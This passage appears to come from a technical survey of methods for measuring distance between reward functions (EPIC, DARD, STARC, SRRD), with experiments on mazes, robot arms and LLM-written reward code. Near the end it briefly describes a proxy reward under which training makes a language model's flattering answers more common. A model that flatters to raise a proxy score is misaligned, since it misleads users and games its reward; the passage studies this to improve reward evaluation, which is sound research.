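Gleave and colleagues compared EPIC with two simpler distances. One is the Pearson distance between the returns of whole episodes. The other searches for the closest pair of rewards after allowing for shaping and scaling. In a task where an agent moves along a line to the origin, EPIC correctly put equivalent rewards less than 0.001 apart, while the other two put one such pair 0.56 and 0.58 apart. Comparing returns fails there because shaping shifts an episode's return by an amount that depends on where the episode begins, and the starting places vary. The search took 31 hours, while a rough version of EPIC took 17 seconds.

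Their main test was a maze in which an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards in four ways, measured each one's distance from the true reward, and trained new agents on each learned reward with nine random seeds. They also trained agents in a second maze with the wall on the other side. The last row of the table shows Mirage, a deliberately misleading reward they designed by hand. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal.

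| Reward | EPIC, random behaviour | EPIC, expert behaviour | EPIC, mixture | True return | True return, second maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
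| Mirage | 0.017 | below 0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distances separate the two useful rewards from the two useless ones, whichever behaviour supplies the transitions. They are less reliable for ranking the rewards within each group. The reward fitted to comparisons was about twice as far from the true reward as the one fitted to labels, but agents did about equally well with either in the first maze and somewhat better with it in the second. The regret bound is too loose to guarantee any of these results, since at γ = 0.99 and with K at its minimum of 1, a distance of 0.036 still allows a loss of 57 times the size of the reward.

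The AIRL rows show the same pattern as McKinney's experiments. The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards had returns of −5.4 and −5.1, close to the best possible, but new agents trained on the same rewards failed. EPIC identified these rewards as bad even though the original policies performed well.

Mirage shows how much the measured distance depends on which transitions are sampled. Random behaviour rarely reaches the remote spot because it lies on the far side of the wall, and the expert has no reason to go there. On transitions from either one, Mirage looks nearly identical to the true reward, but an agent that optimises Mirage heads for that spot. A mixture of the two gets around the wall and then wanders, so it visits the spot often enough to reveal the difference. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions. They add that every black-box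 test is limited by its coverage in this way, including the usual one of training a policy and watching it.

### DARD: comparing only plausible moves

EPIC's canonical form averages over random pairs of states, so it needs the reward for moves that can't happen, such as a robot jumping across a room. This is harmless for a hand-written formula, but a neural network has never seen such moves in training, so its output for them may be arbitrary.

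*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) replaces EPIC's random next states with states the agent could reach. Its *Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance* (DARD) uses a model of the environment to compare a transition from s to s′ with other moves available from s and from s′. The last term of the formula pairs the successors of s with the successors of s′. A few of those moves may still be impossible, but they are far closer to real ones than EPIC's.

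One test of the EPIC and DARD distances used a task where an agent has to reach a goal among bouncing balls. A network that closely fitted a shaped version of the true reward had an EPIC distance of 0.69 from the true reward, hardly better than an unrelated reward. Its DARD distance was 0.03, and agents trained on it did very well. In another test, with a simulated robot arm, EPIC rated a reward learned from comparisons as slightly closer to the true reward than one fitted to reward values (0.165 against 0.182), although agents trained on the first had a return of 33 and agents trained on the second 82. DARD ranked the two correctly (0.064 against 0.050), but such a small gap would hardly suggest so large a difference in return. Using a learned model of the environment instead of the real dynamics changed most of the distances only a little.

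DARD works badly when all the moves available from a state have nearly the same reward, as happens with robots that act in very short time steps. The differences it relies on are then smaller than the network's errors. Skalse and colleagues make a more basic objection that nobody has proved a regret bound for DARD. They also show that impossible transitions can still affect it. In their example, every action moves the agent one step around a loop of three states. Two rewards give 0 on every possible move but differ on the impossible ones. All policies are therefore equally good under either reward, but the DARD distance between the two rewards is positive.

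### STARC, step by step

EPIC and DARD remove the effects of shaping and scale but not of S′-redistribution, the third change that preserves the policy ordering. *STARC* (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that removes the effects of all three.

The first step is again a canonical form. Skalse and colleagues offer several, of which the simplest to compute uses any fixed policy π, such as one that acts at random, and its value function V:

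c(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) ] − V(s)

This is the advantage of action a under π, which neither shaping nor redistribution changes.

The second step divides each reward's canonical form by its size. Size is usually the square root of the sum of squared values, but it can also be the gap between the expected returns of the best and worst policies, which gives every non-trivial reward a gap of 1 after division. The third step measures how far apart the two normalized rewards are, using any ordinary distance or any function that stays within constant factors of such a distance. This distance is zero exactly when the two rewards order all policies the same way in the given environment.

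Skalse and colleagues judge a distance d by two properties. Let J₁ and J₂ be the expected returns under rewards R₁ and R₂. The distance is *sound* if there is a constant U such that, whenever J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

The distance is *sound* if, whenever an agent moves to a policy that R₂ ranks at least as high as its current one, the loss under R₁ is at most a fixed multiple of the distance, as a share of the gap between the best and worst expected returns under R₁. The distance is *complete* if there is a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some such move loses at least L times the distance multiplied by that gap. Soundness therefore ensures that a small distance rules out a large loss, and completeness ensures that a large distance reflects a real disagreement between the rewards.

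Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is both sound and complete. The idea behind the proof is geometric. Removing everything from a reward that doesn't affect how it ranks policies leaves a direction in the space of transition frequencies that policies can achieve. If two rewards point in nearly the same direction, a policy that gains under one can lose only a little under the other. All STARC distances agree with the angle between these directions up to constant factors, and so does any other distance that is both sound and complete. Skalse and colleagues call this essentially a complete answer to how to measure distances between rewards. But the constant factors can be large, so the result doesn't make all STARC distances equally useful in practice.

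### Where EPIC fails the test

A version of the two-room example shows why EPIC isn't sound. The agent now presses a left or a right button, but a coin toss decides which room it is in next, whichever button it presses. Two rewards both give 1 when the agent stays in its room and −1 when it changes rooms. The first also adds 0.01 for pressing left and subtracts 0.01 for pressing right, while the second does the reverse.

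The agent can't influence the coin, so only the rewards for the buttons affect how policies rank, and the two reward functions rank every pair of policies in opposite orders. Their EPIC distance is only 0.01, because the large rewards that depend on the coin are the same in both and largely determine the correlation. STARC averages over the coin first, which leaves only the rewards for the buttons. After normalisation these are exact opposites, so the STARC distance is the maximum possible.

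Skalse and colleagues use the same construction in the general proof. They scale a reward and its negative down until both are tiny, then add nearly the same large S′-redistribution to each. The two resulting rewards still rank policies in opposite orders, but a distance that removes only shaping can place them arbitrarily close together. The proof holds for any transition probabilities and for every distance built like EPIC.

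This doesn't contradict the bound that Gleave and colleagues proved, because their bound is relative to the size of the rewards, not to what the agent can gain. In the example with γ = 0.9, the best policy has an expected return of 0.1 and the worst −0.1. Optimising the wrong reward loses 0.2, the largest possible loss. With K = 8, the EPIC bound permits a loss of more than 12, so it is correct but not useful here.

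EPIC isn't complete either. Suppose one reward gives 1 for pressing left in room A if the agent ends up in A, and 0.1 if it ends up in B. A second reward swaps these two numbers, and both rewards are 0 everywhere else. Whatever the dynamics, both rank policies by how often the agent presses left in A, with later presses discounted. At γ = 0.9 and with equal weight on all transitions, their EPIC distance is 0.70, about the same as for two unrelated rewards.

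Skalse and colleagues tested how much this matters for less contrived rewards by generating 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. They calculated how well each of 223 distance measures correlated with regret, which here means the loss from using the policy that is optimal under the other reward.

| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
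| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC, with sums of squares | 0.856 |
| STARC, with sums of absolute values | 0.873 |
| EPIC's canonical form, with the largest single difference | 0.052 |

STARC's canonical form beat EPIC's in 40 of the 42 combinations of normalisation and final distance, but the last row shows that those later steps can matter more than the canonical form. On the simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues could only estimate a STARC distance from samples, on a scale from 0 to 2. They estimated that the true reward was 0.90 from a shaped copy of itself, 1.26 from a reward with a second, less valuable target, 1.38 from a random reward and 1.71 from its own negative. The order is right, but the first number should be 0. Sampling noise never cancels in this sum, because every error counts as distance. Such estimates can rank candidate rewards, but they can't be used in a regret bound.

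### When most transitions are missing

All of these distances require averaging over many transitions, but a dataset may contain only a few. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, give the example of a 10-by-10 grid. The grid has at least 10,000 conceivable moves between pairs of cells, but fewer than 400 are possible for an agent that walks one cell at a time.

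When EPIC's averages are missing some of their terms, the shaping potentials no longer cancel. Nyanhongo and colleagues applied 1,000 random shapings to one reward in an eight-state environment and computed the canonical value of a single transition after each. The value never changed with complete data, but its standard deviation was 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

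The *Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance* (SRRD) first takes averages over the moves that follow from s, from s′ and from the dataset as a whole. This leaves some shaping behind, so SRRD cancels it with four more averages, taken one step further along. Two of the eight terms in the formula still need moves that may be missing from the data, but the design ensures that at least some of these moves are usually present. Let M be the largest potential and Z the largest reward. If the data contain nearly all the moves that follow the dynamics, the leftover shaping, relative to the largest value the canonical form could take, is at most M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. These are upper limits, so they don't guarantee that SRRD has the smallest error in every dataset.

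Nyanhongo and colleagues sampled a reward and a shaped copy of it on 20-by-20 grids, so the correct distance between them was zero. SRRD got close to zero with far less data than the other methods. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, the data always covered less than 10% of conceivable transitions, and EPIC did almost as badly as using no canonical form.

They also tried to identify which of several agents had produced a set of trajectories, by computing a reward for each set and finding the closest labelled rewards. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 combinations of task and reward type, and significantly more accurate than DARD in 24. In the strategy game StarCraft II, for example, with the game score as the reward, accuracy was 76.5% for SRRD, 69.5% for DARD and 67.4% for EPIC.

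Nyanhongo and colleagues left STARC out of the comparison because it needs a value function. They argue that computing one can take about as many resources as training a policy, which direct comparison was meant to avoid. This overstates the problem, since the policy in STARC's canonical form doesn't have to be trained and can act at random. Skalse and colleagues point out that the values can even come from a different environment chosen to make them easy to compute. Still, estimating values takes data, and no one has shown how STARC performs when data are as sparse as in these tests.

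### One environment or many

STARC's advantage depends on knowing where the agent will act. In the coin-toss rooms, it is right to call the two reward functions opposites. But if the agent later moves to a building where it can choose its room, it should stay put under either function, and the rewards for the buttons hardly matter. EPIC's distance of 0.01 describes how the two functions compare well in that building, but very poorly in the coin-toss rooms.

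No distance can have both guarantees everywhere. Gleave and colleagues note that if the next state is random whatever the agent does, and the rewards depend only on the states, every policy does equally well, so the regret is zero however different the rewards are. A distance that ignores the dynamics therefore can't also be a lower bound on regret. Skalse and colleagues suggest using the dynamics of the environment where the agent will eventually act, which is sensible if there is only one such environment and someone can sample from it. EPIC with broad coverage is safer for a reward meant to work in several environments, or in one that doesn't exist yet. DARD and SRRD are practical compromises for learned rewards and limited data.

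All of these measures need another reward to compare the learned one with. Yu and colleagues recommend them especially for datasets that contain the true rewards, but such datasets are rare outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned rewards with one another instead, arguing that if several methods arrive at similar rewards, those rewards are more likely to be right. But methods that learn from the same flawed judgements could all make the same mistake.

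### What a small distance says about training

EPIC's bound compares two policies that are already optimal. STARC's guarantee applies to any two policies, so it also limits how much true reward a half-trained agent can have lost while its proxy reward rose. Neither result shows which policies an agent will pass through, how long training will take, or whether the agent will improve.

A pseudometric can't show how differently two rewards will train, because it is designed to ignore many of the properties that affect learning. For example, every STARC distance between the goal reward and the action penalty in the 60-state chain is zero, although Q-learning was much slower with the goal reward. Multiplying a reward model's scores by ten also leaves every distance unchanged, even though it changes the best policy under a fixed KL penalty.

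Wulfe and colleagues' results include a case where two rewards at distance zero trained agents differently. In the bouncing-balls task, agents trained on the true reward had an average return of 9.6. Agents trained on a shaped version, at a distance of exactly zero, averaged 12.0 under the true reward. Agents trained on a reward learned from comparisons, at a DARD distance of 0.11, averaged 10.8. So the true and shaped rewards produced results further apart than the true and learned rewards, which really differ. In the robot arm task, shaping made no clear difference (78.4 against 82.4, with large error margins). Each figure averages only five runs, so the size of these effects is uncertain, but the gap between 9.6 and 12.0 is several times the standard errors.

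Coverage is a further difficulty for language models, because the distance depends on how the responses are weighted. In the earlier example of poor, good and flattering answers, the proxy scores were 0, 1 and 2 and the true rewards were 0, 1 and −1. For a single prompt, EPIC reduces to the Pearson distance between the scores. If we weight the answers by how often the reference model gives them, the distance is only 0.29, because just 1% of them are flattering. If we weight all three equally, it is 0.87. Training makes flattering answers more common, so a distance measured on the reference model's responses understates how much the two rewards will disagree on the policy's responses later in training.

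*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports the largest recent test of whether distance predicts results. It studies systems in which a language model writes reward functions as code, an algorithm trains a robot policy on each, and the language model revises the code after seeing how the policies did. The benchmarks include a hand-written *reference reward*, which the language model never sees. The paper measures the EPIC distance between this reference reward and the best reward from each of five rounds, for four such systems with ten random seeds each.

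| | Ten Meta-World manipulation tasks | Four MuJoCo control tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Typical distance of the generated rewards | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.45 |
| Distance of random rewards | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Pooled rank correlation between distance and benchmark score | −0.08 | +0.08 |

The correlations are practically zero, although they reached 0.4 in either direction on individual tasks. They would be clearly negative if closer rewards had led to better policies. The revisions didn't bring the rewards closer to the reference either. On the manipulation tasks, the distance fell significantly between the first and last rounds in only 1 of 40 combinations of system and task, and rose in 10.

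The choice of data limits what we can conclude about EPIC from this finding. The 1,024 transitions for each comparison came from a competent policy, either scripted or trained with PPO on the reference reward. Like the data for the one-sided comparisons in McKinney's experiments, they include little of a new agent's early behaviour. Two rewards may agree perfectly on good behaviour even if only one guides a new agent towards it. Gleave and colleagues' expert data had the same gap and failed to expose Mirage.

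The rewards were also all fairly good, since each was the best of its round and nearly all were much closer to the reference than a random reward was. In the maze experiment, by contrast, the distances of the learned rewards ran from 0.03 to 0.93 and separated success from failure. EPIC may be able to tell related rewards from unrelated ones but not rank the related ones.

The reference reward also differs somewhat from the benchmark's score. On the manipulation tasks, the score is the share of episodes in which the robot succeeds at some point, while the reference reward also gives credit for reaching, grasping and placing along the way. A generated reward could differ from the reference on those intermediate steps and still lead to more successes. Finally, the researchers deliberately used a modest learner, PPO with default settings and a million steps per policy, because a stronger one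 solves several of the tasks with almost any reasonable reward. With such limited training, the score depends heavily on how easy a reward is to learn from, and EPIC removes part of that information when it converts rewards to canonical form before comparing them.
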